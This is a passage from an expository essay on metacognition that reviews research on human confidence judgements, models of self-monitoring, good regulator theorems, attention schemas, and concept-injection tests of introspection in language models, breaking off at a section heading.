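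A stronger test is whether people judge their accuracy better after choosing than before. Only the second-order model predicts this, because it treats the choice as evidence about one's own accuracy. In an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, people studied anagrams and then decided whether a word on the screen was the solution. Their confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better when they gave them after the decision than before it. The model also predicts lower overall confidence after a choice. Confidence was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which people judged their accuracy better when they could use information about their own response. Overall confidence fell in only one of them.

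People who rate their confidence later have also had more time to think, which could explain some of the improvement. Fleming and colleagues avoided this problem by stimulating the premotor cortex, a region that prepares movements. Confidence in correct answers fell when the magnetic pulses favoured the response a person did not make and rose when they favoured the response the person did make, while accuracy stayed the same. The state of the motor system therefore affects confidence, which is hard to explain if people base their confidence on the visual evidence alone. But the pulses may have made a movement feel smoother or rougher, and people may treat a smooth response as a sign of being right. In that case, they would be using a second signal rather than inferring how reliable they are.

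Under direct read-out, confidence uses only the evidence behind the choice, so it also can't separate right answers from wrong ones better than that evidence allows. Fleming and Daw say that, in their experience, people routinely exceed this limit, while Maniscalco and Lau have suggested that such results may be statistical artefacts. In the second-order model, people should exceed the limit whenever the second sample is much less noisy than the first.

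The most direct evidence for a self-model comes from changing what people believe about themselves. Fleming describes an experiment by Marcke and colleagues in which people received false feedback about how their scores compared with those of others. The feedback changed their confidence but not their accuracy or response times, so a belief about one's own ability can affect a confidence judgement. Still, a single stored number for "how good I am at this" would be enough to produce this effect, and a number that only raises or lowers all one's ratings is a very simple self-model. The evidence would be stronger if people applied what they had learned only where it was relevant, for example by becoming less confident about objects at the edge of vision but not at the centre. Winter and Peters found that people misjudge the noise in their peripheral vision and are too confident about what they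 see there.

### Fourteen models and three datasets

Shekhar and Rahnev (2023), in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, compared 14 models of confidence, including direct read-out and the second-order model. As far as they knew, nobody had fitted the second-order model to real data before. They used three existing datasets:

| Task | People | Trials each | Levels of difficulty | How people answered |
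|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a grid held more Xs or Os | 59 | 3,500 | 1 | Choice, then confidence from 1 to 4 |
| Which way a faint striped patch tilted | 20 | 2,800 | 3 | One click for both, with confidence from 50 to 100 per cent |
| Which way a cloud of dots moved | 45 | 1,600 | 8 | One click for both, with confidence from 1 to 4 |

They scored each model on how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. In the letter and tilt tasks, the best model was direct read-out plus what they call metacognitive noise. In this model, people compare the evidence with cut-offs for "fairly sure", "very sure" and so on. The cut-offs vary from trial to trial, and those for high confidence vary most. In the dot task, the best model was one in which people count only the evidence for their chosen answer.

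In another model, confidence depends partly on visibility, so people feel surer when they see the stimulus clearly. This model did well in both tasks that varied in difficulty. Shekhar and Rahnev combined this visibility heuristic with the wobbling cut-offs, and the combined model outperformed both original models and the model that had done best in the dot task.

The second-order model trailed the best of the original 14 in every dataset, by about 219 points in the letter task, more than 225 in the tilt task and more than 1,063 in the dot task. For judgements like these, a single stream of evidence with a noisy reading rule describes people better than an optimal inference from two samples. Neither the noisy reading rule nor the visibility heuristic requires a self-model. The heuristic adds a second cue, but people can use it simply by being habitually surer when things look clear.

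The tasks were a poor test of the second-order model, though. In the tilt and dot tasks, people gave their choice and their confidence with the same click, so the choice could hardly inform the confidence. The confidence scale in the tilt task went no lower than 50 per cent, so people could not report that they had probably made an error. People chose before rating their confidence only in the letter task, where the second-order model ranked third. That ranking is weak evidence, because data with a single level of difficulty did not reliably distinguish this model from others.

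### Why a good fit leaves the mechanism open

Some models with different mechanisms make identical predictions. For example, adding Gaussian noise to the evidence gives the same results as adding it to the cut-offs. Shekhar and Rahnev prefer to put the noise in the cut-offs, and suggest that it could arise because people can't hold their cut-offs steady or because they use information that the model leaves out. If someone's confidence also depends on how quickly they answered, or on a belief that they do badly when tired, those influences will appear as noise in a model that omits them. A model with a single signal and metacognitive noise can therefore fit well even when the person is using a self-model.

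Shekhar and Rahnev tested whether their data could distinguish the models by generating artificial data from each one and checking whether the fitting procedure identified its source. The procedure identified most models when the data included several levels of difficulty. One exception was an older model by Jang and colleagues, which also has two correlated samples but takes confidence directly from the second, without inferring anything about the first. Unfortunately, this model is the natural rival to the second-order model. Fleming and Daw point out that the two make opposite predictions about what happens when the samples become more strongly correlated. Jang's observers should get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, because confidence then follows the choice more closely, while second-order observers should get worse, because they lose the independent information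 that exposes errors. In Shekhar and Rahnev's data, however, the procedure could not reliably recover the second-order model's correlation from any of the three designs.

Even a model that outperformed all its rivals would describe what the brain computes without showing how. Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012) make this criticism of signal detection theory in *Higher order thoughts in action*. They consider the theory a useful description, but one that doesn't explain where the cut-offs come from. They propose instead a pair of artificial neural networks. The first learns to classify stimuli. The second takes the first network's entire activity as input and learns to judge whether the first has answered correctly.

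The second network could come to behave much like Fleming and Daw's observer without storing an estimate of noise. Whether it has a self-model would depend on whether it had memorised which patterns of activity go with errors or formed separable representations of how the first network works. Fitting models to confidence ratings from a stable task can't show which it has done.

A judgement can be sensitive to noise without relying on a representation of that noise. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* concerns people's sense of having caused an event. Sensory noise changed how much a delay affected their ratings. A model with no estimate of its own noise could in principle produce the same interaction, so the result is consistent with people taking their own noise into account but doesn't show that they did.

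### Right about being wrong

*Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) reports that some people's confidence tracked their accuracy even though their answers were no better than chance. This is hard to explain by direct read-out. The researchers pooled data from 450 volunteers in eight experiments on artificial grammar, in which people memorise strings of letters and only then learn that the strings followed complex rules. The volunteers saw 60 or 64 new strings, half of which obeyed the rules, and said whether each was grammatical and how confident they were.

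Scott and colleagues selected people who scored at or below chance in the first three-quarters of the test, then analysed their final quarter. Using the same trials for both steps would have been misleading, since some of the people selected would just have been unlucky. The 33 people selected were still at chance in the final quarter, yet they were right about 9 percentage points more often when they expressed some confidence than when they said they were guessing. The difference was 8 points for 165 people who had performed above chance.

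Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, this should not happen if one signal drives both the choice and the confidence. Chance performance means the signal is distributed in the same way for grammatical and ungrammatical strings, so its distance from the cut-off is unrelated to whether an answer is right. The second-order model can produce this result if its two samples are only weakly correlated. If the sample behind the choice were almost pure noise and the second sample were informative, people would choose at random but could often tell which choices were wrong.

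That explanation needs a second source of information, but not a self-model. People might have a vague sense that a string looked wrong, which lowered their confidence without affecting their answer. Blind insight would then be a lone self-signal working separately from the decision it monitors. The finding is also fairly fragile, because it rests on 33 people and the main statistical test gave a p value of 0.028. Two other measures of metacognition agreed, but they came from the same answers.

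### Would I choose the same again?

People feel more or less confident even in choices that have no right answer, such as which car to buy, so confidence can't always be an estimate of the chance of being right, the meaning used so far. Fleming notes that even in perception, confidence follows the choice a person tends to make more closely than accuracy. When an illusion biases what people choose, it often biases their confidence in the same direction. Asher Koriat and others have proposed that confidence reflects self-consistency, or how likely a person would be to make the same choice if asked again.

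Plate, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*, applied this idea to preferences. They recruited 128 people online for three tasks: judging the tilt of a pattern, choosing between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later, and choosing between a certain sum and a lottery. After each choice about money, participants rated how confident they were that it reflected their true preference. Confidence was lowest when the two options were worth about the same to the participant, which is when people's choices are least predictable.

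Plate and colleagues used a model that divides the strength of the evidence by an estimate of how noisy that evidence is. If one option seems better by 8 units and the person takes the noise to be 4, the result is 2. But the noise estimate varies, so on another trial the person might take the noise to be 8, and the same difference in value would give 1. The more this estimate fluctuates, the less closely confidence matches the reliability of the choices. People whose estimates were steady in one money task tended to have steady estimates in the other, though the link with the tilt task was weaker.

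Consistency makes it easier to say that confidence is about the person. When someone chooses a dessert, no fact about the world makes the choice correct, so a high confidence rating can't simply mean that the answer matches the stimulus. It could still mean that the cake seems much better than the fruit, which is about the desserts as that person values them. Dividing by the noise strengthens the case that confidence is about the person, because how much someone's valuations fluctuate is a fact about them.

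A person can be confident in this way without imagining making the same choice a hundred times. A strong signal with little noise will usually lead to the same choice again, so a quantity that measures signal strength against noise predicts consistency whether or not the person represents consistency itself. The noise estimate could be a stored belief about oneself, but it could also come from the current signal. Fleming describes work by Geurts and colleagues, who used brain scans to measure how precisely a person's visual cortex represented a tilted pattern on each trial. People were less confident when the representation was less precise, even when the pattern was identical. If the brain can measure its noise on each trial, a second signal can supply some of the information that would otherwise come from a self-model. This version of the noise-estimate model did fairly well in Shekhar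 and Rahnev's letter and tilt tasks, about 120 points behind the best model in each, but was far behind in the dot task.

### The cues behind a feeling of knowing

Someone who can't recall the capital of Finland may still feel that they know it. That feeling can't come directly from the strength of an answer that hasn't come to mind, unless some hidden process can access the missing memory.

Koriat argued that people can judge whether they know an answer without direct access to the stored memory. In his 1993 account, they search for the answer and notice how much related information comes to mind. A first letter, a rough number of syllables or a mental image of a harbour strengthens the feeling that they know it. In later work, Koriat and Levy-Sadot combined this cue with the familiarity of the question. In *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*, Friedemann, Bang and Yeung cite both cues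 as an example of metacognitive judgements depending on several sources at once.

Cues like these could explain why people in Nelson and Narens's experiments gave consistent but almost useless judgements about number-word pairs they had seen only once. If a number looked familiar both times they were asked, they would have given the same answer twice, even though the number's familiarity is weak evidence of whether they had stored the word.

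The same dependence on cues produces illusions. Fleming describes experiments in which larger type made people more confident that they would remember words, and brighter images made them more confident that they would remember faces, but neither affected how much they remembered. In another experiment, pictures of disgusted faces, shown too briefly to see consciously, changed people's heart rate and their confidence about which way dots were moving. If people had privileged access to the strength of their own memories, the size of the type should not affect their confidence.

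Studies of brain damage are also evidence against a single general signal of knowing. Friedemann and colleagues report that patients with frontal lobe damage were poor at predicting which answers they would recognise, while other patients with memory loss were not. Damage to the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, impaired people's predictions about what they would recognise but not their confidence judgements about answers they had already given. In a different study, damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes impaired confidence judgements but not predictions. One study used sentences and the other used faces, which makes the results harder to compare, but a feeling of knowing and confidence in an answer probably depend on partly separate processes.

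Fleming takes the illusions as evidence of an implicit self-model, in which people assume that what comes easily to mind is likely to be right. But the illusions don't require a self-model. Ease of processing is a single quantity, and people could have learned to feel confident when it is high, much as a dog learns to expect food when it hears a bowl. They would not need to represent their memory, or why ease and accuracy go together. Hu and colleagues offer better support for a self-model. They suggest that people judge how well they have learned something by combining how easy it felt with beliefs about what helps memory, including false ones, such as the belief that large type is easier to remember. Unlike a learned association, such a belief could change as soon as someone told them it was false.

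## What happens to a self-signal when conditions change?

The difference between a learned association and a belief about oneself matters most when conditions change. A small calculation shows by how much.

### Twice the noise

The observer in the earlier example judges from one noisy sample whether dots drift right (+1) or left (−1). When the noise has a standard deviation σ of 1, the earlier formula gives a sample of strength 1 a confidence of 0.88. If σ then doubles, perhaps because the observer has slept badly, the same sample warrants a confidence of only 0.62.

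An observer with a fixed rule has learned that a sample of strength 1 means 0.88, and she goes on reporting 0.88. An observer who learns from feedback does better, but slowly. Suppose that after each sample of about this strength, she moves her stored value a tenth of the way towards 1 if she was right and towards 0 if she was wrong. On average, each of these trials closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after ten of them her confidence averages

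0.62 + 0.26 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.71

After twenty it averages 0.65. She also has to wait for relevant trials. If she treats all samples with strengths between 0.5 and 1.5 alike, only about a third of her trials count, so she needs about thirty trials to get ten relevant ones. She has to relearn separately what stronger and weaker samples mean.

An observer who represents σ as a separate quantity, and learns that it is now 2, can report a confidence of 0.62 on the next trial. She can also lower her confidence in a sample of strength 2 from 0.98 to 0.73 before she has seen one.

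Whether the fixed rule does any harm depends on how the observer uses her confidence. Stronger samples are still more likely to be right, so she loses nothing if she has to pick her ten surest answers out of a hundred. But if she skips every question on which her confidence is below 0.7, she will answer many that she should skip.

The observer who represents σ must still find out that it has changed. She might notice that her samples are more spread out, with a variance of 5 instead of 2. But the variance would also be 5 if σ were still 1 and the dots had become clearer, with true values of +2 and −2. A sample of strength 1 would then warrant a confidence of 0.98. If she wrongly attributes the wider spread to the dots, her confidence rises when it should fall, and she does worse than the fixed rule. Her self-model therefore helps only if it correctly identifies what has changed. More samples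 could help her do this, because clearer dots would produce two separate clusters.

A system can also adjust quickly to familiar conditions without knowing what changed, by storing several rules and switching between them. Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, propose a somewhat similar brain architecture with many pairs of models. One model in each pair infers what is in the world from sensory data, and the other reconstructs the data from that inference. If the reconstruction is close to the data and reward prediction errors are small, the pair receives a high "responsibility signal", which gives it more control over behaviour and more of the learning. Similarly, an observer could keep one rule for when she is rested and another for when she is tired, and use whichever has lately made smaller errors. She would have no rule ready for a level of noise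 she had never experienced.

### Reversing what ease means

Noise weakens the link between a signal and what it indicates, but the link can also reverse. People rate statements they have seen before as more likely to be true than new ones. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, explains this as learned. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and in everyday life, easily processed statements are more often true. If so, people should be able to learn the opposite. In training, participants read false statements in high colour contrast, which made them easy to read, and true statements in low contrast. They came to treat ease as a sign of falsehood.

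*The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency* applies the same kind of reversal to recognition memory, where people normally take ease as a sign that they have seen an item before. One experiment varied ease through colour contrast and another through how much people had to mentally rotate an item.

These experiments separate the signal from the response to it. In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl used a statistical model that distinguishes recollecting a statement from finding it easy to process. They concluded that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people can change how they interpret that ease. Similarly, in the memory search in the first section, the number f stayed up to date but the threshold did not.

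Learning the reversal does not require a self-model. A single stored weight, which sets how much ease counts towards truth, could start positive and become negative during training. Better evidence for a self-model would come from people who were told, without any training, that easy statements would be false this time. If they understood the link between ease and truth, they could reverse their judgements from the first statement.

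It is also unclear how widely people apply the reversal once they have learned it. In one of Unkelbach's experiments, people who had learned it with colour contrast applied it to another source of ease. Later work found that the reversal was harder to learn when repetition produced the ease, and that a reversal learned with contrast did not carry over to repetition. If the brain had one signal of ease and one learned interpretation of it, the reversal should carry over every time. Where it doesn't, people may have several signals, or they may have learned only that statements printed in high contrast tend to be false, which is a rule about the statements rather than about their own processing.

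### Learning when nobody marks the answers

If no one had marked her answers, the observer who learned from feedback would have kept her stored value at 0.88 however many errors she made. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or absent. Hainguerlot, Vergnaud and de Gardelle (2018), in *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*, give the example of a radiologist who learns only after surgery whether a scan showed a tumour. They asked whether confidence could replace feedback.

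Their 65 participants judged which of two circles contained more dots and never found out whether they were right. In one session of 600 trials, a geometric shape appeared before the dots. The left circle was correct 75 per cent of the time after one shape, the right circle was correct 75 per cent of the time after another, and a third shape gave no information about the answer. Participants knew there were three such cues but had to work out which shape was which. In a separate session of 512 trials, they rated their confidence after each choice.

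It is easy to see why confidence might help. Suppose a participant is right on 71 per cent of trials, the level the researchers aimed for, and goes only by her own answers. After the shape that predicts the left circle, she will answer "left" on

0.75 × 0.71 + 0.25 × 0.29 = 0.605

of the trials, compared with half of them after the neutral shape. If her confidence identified every error, she could correct her answers in retrospect and recover the full 75 per cent. The difference between the two shapes would grow from about 10 percentage points to 25.

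Thirty-five people identified all three shapes, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Hainguerlot and colleagues measured how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well the person could tell the circles apart. Those who identified the shapes scored 0.97 on average and the others 0.76. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), but the score still predicted learning after the researchers controlled for memory, initial accuracy and motivation. Those who had learned the shapes also used them, and were right on 80 per cent of trials when the shape pointed to the correct circle and 66 per cent when it pointed to the wrong one. The others were right on 70 per cent either way.

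The study did not manipulate confidence, so some other ability may explain both good confidence judgements and good learning. Kawato and Cortese report a similar correlation from a reward-learning experiment in which the best action depended on patterns in participants' brain activity that the participants knew nothing about. People with better metacognition in a perceptual task earned larger rewards. Reward prediction errors also tended to be smaller when confidence was high, and this link grew stronger over three days.

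When a person learns by using her own confidence as feedback, that confidence needs to rank her answers but need not be calibrated. She can therefore keep learning about the world after a change in noise has made the confidence values wrong. But she cannot tell from her confidence alone that the values are wrong, because she has nothing independent to compare them with.

### Learning which strategy to trust

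People also learn which of their own ways of thinking to rely on. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments on this with 2,328 participants. Each participant faced 13 realistic moral dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and cost–benefit reasoning favoured the other. After each choice, they read about the outcome. For some participants, the cost–benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly, and for others the reverse was true.

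People adapted modestly. In the first experiment, the share choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52 per cent on the first dilemma to 68 per cent on the last when cost–benefit reasoning succeeded, and fell from 56 to 44 per cent when following rules succeeded.

Maier and colleagues then asked what people had learned, using the terms "model-based" and "model-free" in a sense close to that of reinforcement learning. Their model-free learner stores one value for each strategy and corrects it by a prediction error, the difference between how right the decision now seems and the stored value. Their model-based learner stores the probability that each strategy will lead to a good outcome. For instance, a learner that begins as if it had seen one good and one bad result from cost–benefit reasoning, and then sees three good and one bad, puts the probability of a good outcome at 4/6. The researchers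 compared both with learners that credit the outcome to acting or not acting, whatever strategy led to the choice. This gave the following estimates of how many participants each type of learner described best:

| Experiment | What succeeded | Model-based, about strategies | Model-free, about strategies | Model-based, about acting or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cost–benefit reasoning | 79% | 8% | 4% |
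| 2 | Rules | 19% | 10% | 62% |
| 3 | Cost–benefit reasoning | 87% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | Rules | 32% | 4% | 56% |
| 4 | Cost–benefit reasoning | 74% | 8% | 9% |
| 4 | Rules | 40% | 1% | 50% |

These figures do not show that most people monitor themselves with a self-model in Carruthers and Williams's sense, because a learner can store how often cost–benefit reasoning works without representing what happens when it reasons. Such a learner has something closer to Nelson and Narens's library of strategies, a small self-model with separate entries. The model-free learner also stores information about its own strategies, but only a single value for each.

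The evidence that people had the richer kind of learning is weaker than the table suggests. Unlike the devaluation experiments with rats, the learning task never changed what an outcome was worth, so the two kinds of learner differed mainly in how they updated their numbers. Maier and colleagues also tested for model-free learning by asking people to imagine harmless versions of harmful acts, such as firing a prop gun. This test would detect a value attached to an act but could easily miss one attached to a strategy.

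It is also uncertain whether people learned about their own thinking. They may instead have learned that options which break a rule for the greater good tend to turn out well. Most of those who said they had taken outcomes into account seemed unaware of what the experimenters were manipulating. For those whose choices suggested learning about strategies, the lesson also affected how they divided money between charities about two hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study. But a lesson about rule-breaking options would have the same effect, since one of the charities supported deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research.

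### The good regulator theorem

So far, a self-model has been an advantage in some conditions. Nelson and Narens make the stronger claim that control requires a model, which they base on a theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970).

The theorem concerns a regulator that responds to events in some system. The event s and the response r together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby assume that each event has a fixed probability, and that a set of probabilities p(r | s) describes how the regulator responds to each one. They define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

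H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, and is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that minimizes entropy always responds to the same event in the same way.

The proof relies on the fact that entropy falls when probability shifts from a less common outcome to a more common one. Suppose that one day in five is cold, and that on cold days a thermostat chooses at random between a setting that leaves the room warm and one that leaves it chilly. On other days the room is always warm. Overall, the room is warm 90 per cent of the time, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.47 bits. If the thermostat always chose the warm setting on cold days, the entropy would fall to zero. The best regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes from the same event. If several responses lead to the same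 outcome, the regulator can keep one and drop the others, which leaves one response per event.

This mapping is all that "model" means in the theorem. A regulator could have it without being able to predict anything, and even if its response never changes. If closed shutters keep a room at the same temperature in all weather, the simplest optimal regulator keeps them closed, and under the theorem this constant response is a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object to the theorem for this reason in *General agents contain world models*. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition is so permissive that it covers systems with no internal model. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls the original title and summary perhaps the most misleading on any mathematics paper. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a regulator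 could be equally successful without being a model in their sense, though such a regulator would be needlessly complicated.

The theorem gives Nelson and Narens very little support when applied to a memory search. A rule that continues the search while the signal f is below 0.8 and stops it otherwise already maps events to responses, so a single signal and its threshold would count as a model of the search.

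The theorem also does not distinguish the three observers whose noise doubled. Conant and Ashby note that when the probabilities of events drift, the best mapping changes too, so the regulator needs a "time-varying model". But the theorem does not specify how the regulator should find the new mapping. The regulator could use trial and error, or it could represent what has changed.

### Beliefs for a doorstop

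Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, reformulated the theorem using a richer idea of a model. Their agent has internal states, acts on an environment and receives sensory input from it. An observer decides which combined states of agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is at least one set of good states that the pair never leaves once it is inside.

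The observer can then read beliefs into the agent's states. Suppose that while a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, its heater is on only between 19 and 22 degrees and off only between 21 and 25. The observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees. After each action and sensory input, the new belief must allow for every state the environment could be in, given the old belief and the new information. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that follow this rule and imply that it always meets its goal.

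The theorem covers all good regulators, including very simple ones. A doorstop regulates a door just by being there. It has only one state, so the observer must always attribute to it the belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, and place many real systems somewhere between the two.

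The model in this theorem is always of the environment, even when the agent regulates its own body temperature. If we redrew the boundary so that a person's memory counted as the environment and whatever controls the search counted as the agent, the theorem would let an observer attribute to the agent beliefs about the person's own memory. But it would also let an observer attribute beliefs to the clock that stops every search after ten seconds, since a reading of seven could be interpreted as the belief that the search has lasted seven seconds. The clock monitors nothing, so beliefs that an observer can attribute this easily are no evidence that a system monitors itself.

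### What broad competence requires

Richens and colleagues instead ask what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent observes the state fully and does not act at random. Each goal is a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault".

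Suppose an agent pursues all goals of up to n steps, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues prove that someone who sees only the agent's choices can work out an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, or within 0.05 if the agent is perfect at goals of up to 201 steps. If the agent does only half as well as possible at goals of up to 51 steps, the error can reach 0.14.

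The method is to offer the agent a choice whose best option depends on P. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The agent presses a green or a red button, then pushes the door ten times. If it pressed green, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. When k is 2, red has a 62 per cent chance of success, and when k is 3, green has a 65 per cent chance. A good agent therefore switches from red to green when k reaches 3, which shows that the door opens about three times in ten. An agent that makes enough such choices well must have this information somewhere in the rule governing its behaviour.

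This result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's because it yields a model that can predict what will happen next. Richens and colleagues also recovered fairly accurate models from simulated agents in a world of 20 states and 5 actions, even though each agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot fully observe their environment, provided that δ is below one half. Oddly, an optimal agent in the proof can move at random after its first choice and achieve its goal without knowing that it has done so. Cifuentes thinks the result might fail if goals had to be achieved quickly.

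Like the other theorems, this one is about the environment, and the probabilities it recovers describe doors and machines. Richens and colleagues also caution that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Richens and colleagues also prove a second theorem, about agents whose goals must be achieved immediately after their first action. Such an agent can be optimal without having learned the probabilities, and nobody could recover them from its choices. Skipping a hard trial or giving up on recalling a name is close to this kind of decision, so the argument for a model is weakest for the behaviour researchers most often use to test for self-monitoring. The main theorem assumes fixed probabilities. For changing conditions, Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that an agent must have learned a causal model of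 its environment if it adapts to a wide enough range of changes.

One can try to apply these results to a person's own mind by treating it as the environment. The states would be conditions such as "has the first letter" or "is distracted", and the actions would include running through the alphabet or taking a break. Someone who could achieve a wide range of multi-step goals in this environment would have to encode how likely each mental action was to lead to each mental state, which would be a self-model. The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but they are demanding. The person would need fairly stable mental habits and reliable success at long sequences of mental steps. An adult who plans a month of revision may come close to this in a narrow area, but nothing in the animal experiments does.

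### A model of one's own attention

In his attention schema theory, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano claims that control requires a self-model. Attention selects some information for further processing. He proposes that the brain also builds a simplified model of its own attention, the attention schema, which describes what attention is doing, predicts what it will do next, and helps control it. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) add in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* that an agent should be able to use its schema to infer where others are attending, and so coordinate better with them.

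Simulations can test whether such a model is useful. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke and Doerig (2024) trained an artificial agent to track and catch a ball in a noisy environment using a movable window of attention. The agent also had spare resources with no assigned use. The less certain the agent was of the window's location, the more these resources helped. During training, they came to track the window even though the researchers had not built an attention schema into the agent.

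The agent's uncertainty would matter because it could make the agent reach for the wrong place. Suppose the window is at position 6 and the ball appears one step to the right of its centre, at 7. An agent that takes the window to be at 5 will reach for the ball at 6. The agent can work out where the ball is from what it sees through the window only if it also has information about its own attention, just as the observer with the doubled noise could interpret her sample only if she knew σ. A fixed rule would be enough if the window always stayed where the agent put it.

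A running estimate of the window's position is a single quantity, so it is still a self-signal. It becomes part of a small self-model if the agent can also predict where an untried command would move the window. Piefke and Doerig's result supports the claim that a learning system will learn to represent its own attention when attention is important and hard to track. It does not show that attention always needs a schema, since the benefit shrank as the agent became more certain of its window's position.

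Liu and colleagues tried several ways of connecting attention to a schema in groups of agents that learned together. In their preliminary results, agents performed best when their schema formed a recurrent loop, so that its earlier states fed back into the control of attention. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a more controlled test of the social claim. One network, the sender, categorises images, and another, the receiver, judges the sender's attention. One, both or neither of them is first trained to predict its own attention. If training the receiver helps, a model of one's own attention makes it easier to learn about someone else's. If training the sender helps, having a schema has changed the sender's attention so that others can read it more easily. In that case a self-model would change the process it represents, whereas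 the observer who learned that her noise had doubled changed only her confidence, not the noise.

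## Do language models report their states from a signal, a self-model or neither?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Researchers can read every number it computes, change some of them, and see whether the model's description of itself changes too. This lets them compare the model's reports with the states behind them, which they can rarely do with a person or an animal.

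A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through dozens of layers, and each layer represents it as a long list of numbers called activations. Any self-signal or self-model would consist of patterns in these numbers. A model might also describe itself without using either, by imitating the many descriptions of inner life in its training text.

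A study that reports "metacognition" in a language model may have found a signal, a self-model or neither. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of the term for language models and often apply it to a model that merely revises its own answer.

### What a self-report has to show

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, which means the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. A model that answers "I am unsure" whenever a question contains a rare name fails this condition, because anyone who sees the question could apply the same rule. The other is second-order computation, which means the report must come from a representation of the model's own task-related representations, for example, one with the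 content "my answer was a guess".

They argue that privileged access is not enough, because everything a language model does depends on its activations. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative uses its activations to do so, and nobody calls that introspection. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. The rule could be very reliable but might work just like a network's detectors for ordinary features of text.

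Shea's account of content is more permissive. On his view, the size detector could be about the system if its correlation with alterations explained how the system performs some task. Singh and colleagues don't choose between theories of content, but they list evidence that would make a second-order reading more convincing. The detector should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer. The detector should also track the alteration rather than the size of the activations when the two don't vary together.

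### Adding a concept to the activations

The most influential test is concept injection, which Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) presented in October 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the method. To find a direction that stands for "bread", he recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. He then added the result, v, to the activations h at one layer while the model answered a different question:

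h ← h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the injection. The model was told that a researcher might inject a "thought" and was asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The text was the same with and without an injection, so the correct answer could not be inferred from it.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. To succeed, a model had to report an injection before using the word for the injected concept, and then name the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one.

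A model can read its own output, so it matters whether it reports an injected concept before or after writing the word. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote the word in the middle of a sentence, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. Hampton's rules for animal experiments exclude a similar shortcut, in which the animal notices its own hesitation.

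Detecting an injection and naming the concept are also different achievements. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, point out that adding a "bread" direction near the end of the network will naturally make it produce the word "bread". Answering "yes" to a question about injections requires something more, since the direction for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of an injection. They measured detection, false alarms and successful naming separately in three versions of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google:

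| Version | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none | Reports it and names the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | about 40% | 42.3% | not given |
| After training as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| After training, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |

Before it was trained as an assistant, the model reported an injection 40 per cent of the time when there was one and about as often when there was none, so its reports show no detection. After the training, it made no false alarms but missed most injections. Macar and colleagues suspected that assistant training teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they removed a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests, and detection rose sharply.

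### A tendency to answer "yes"

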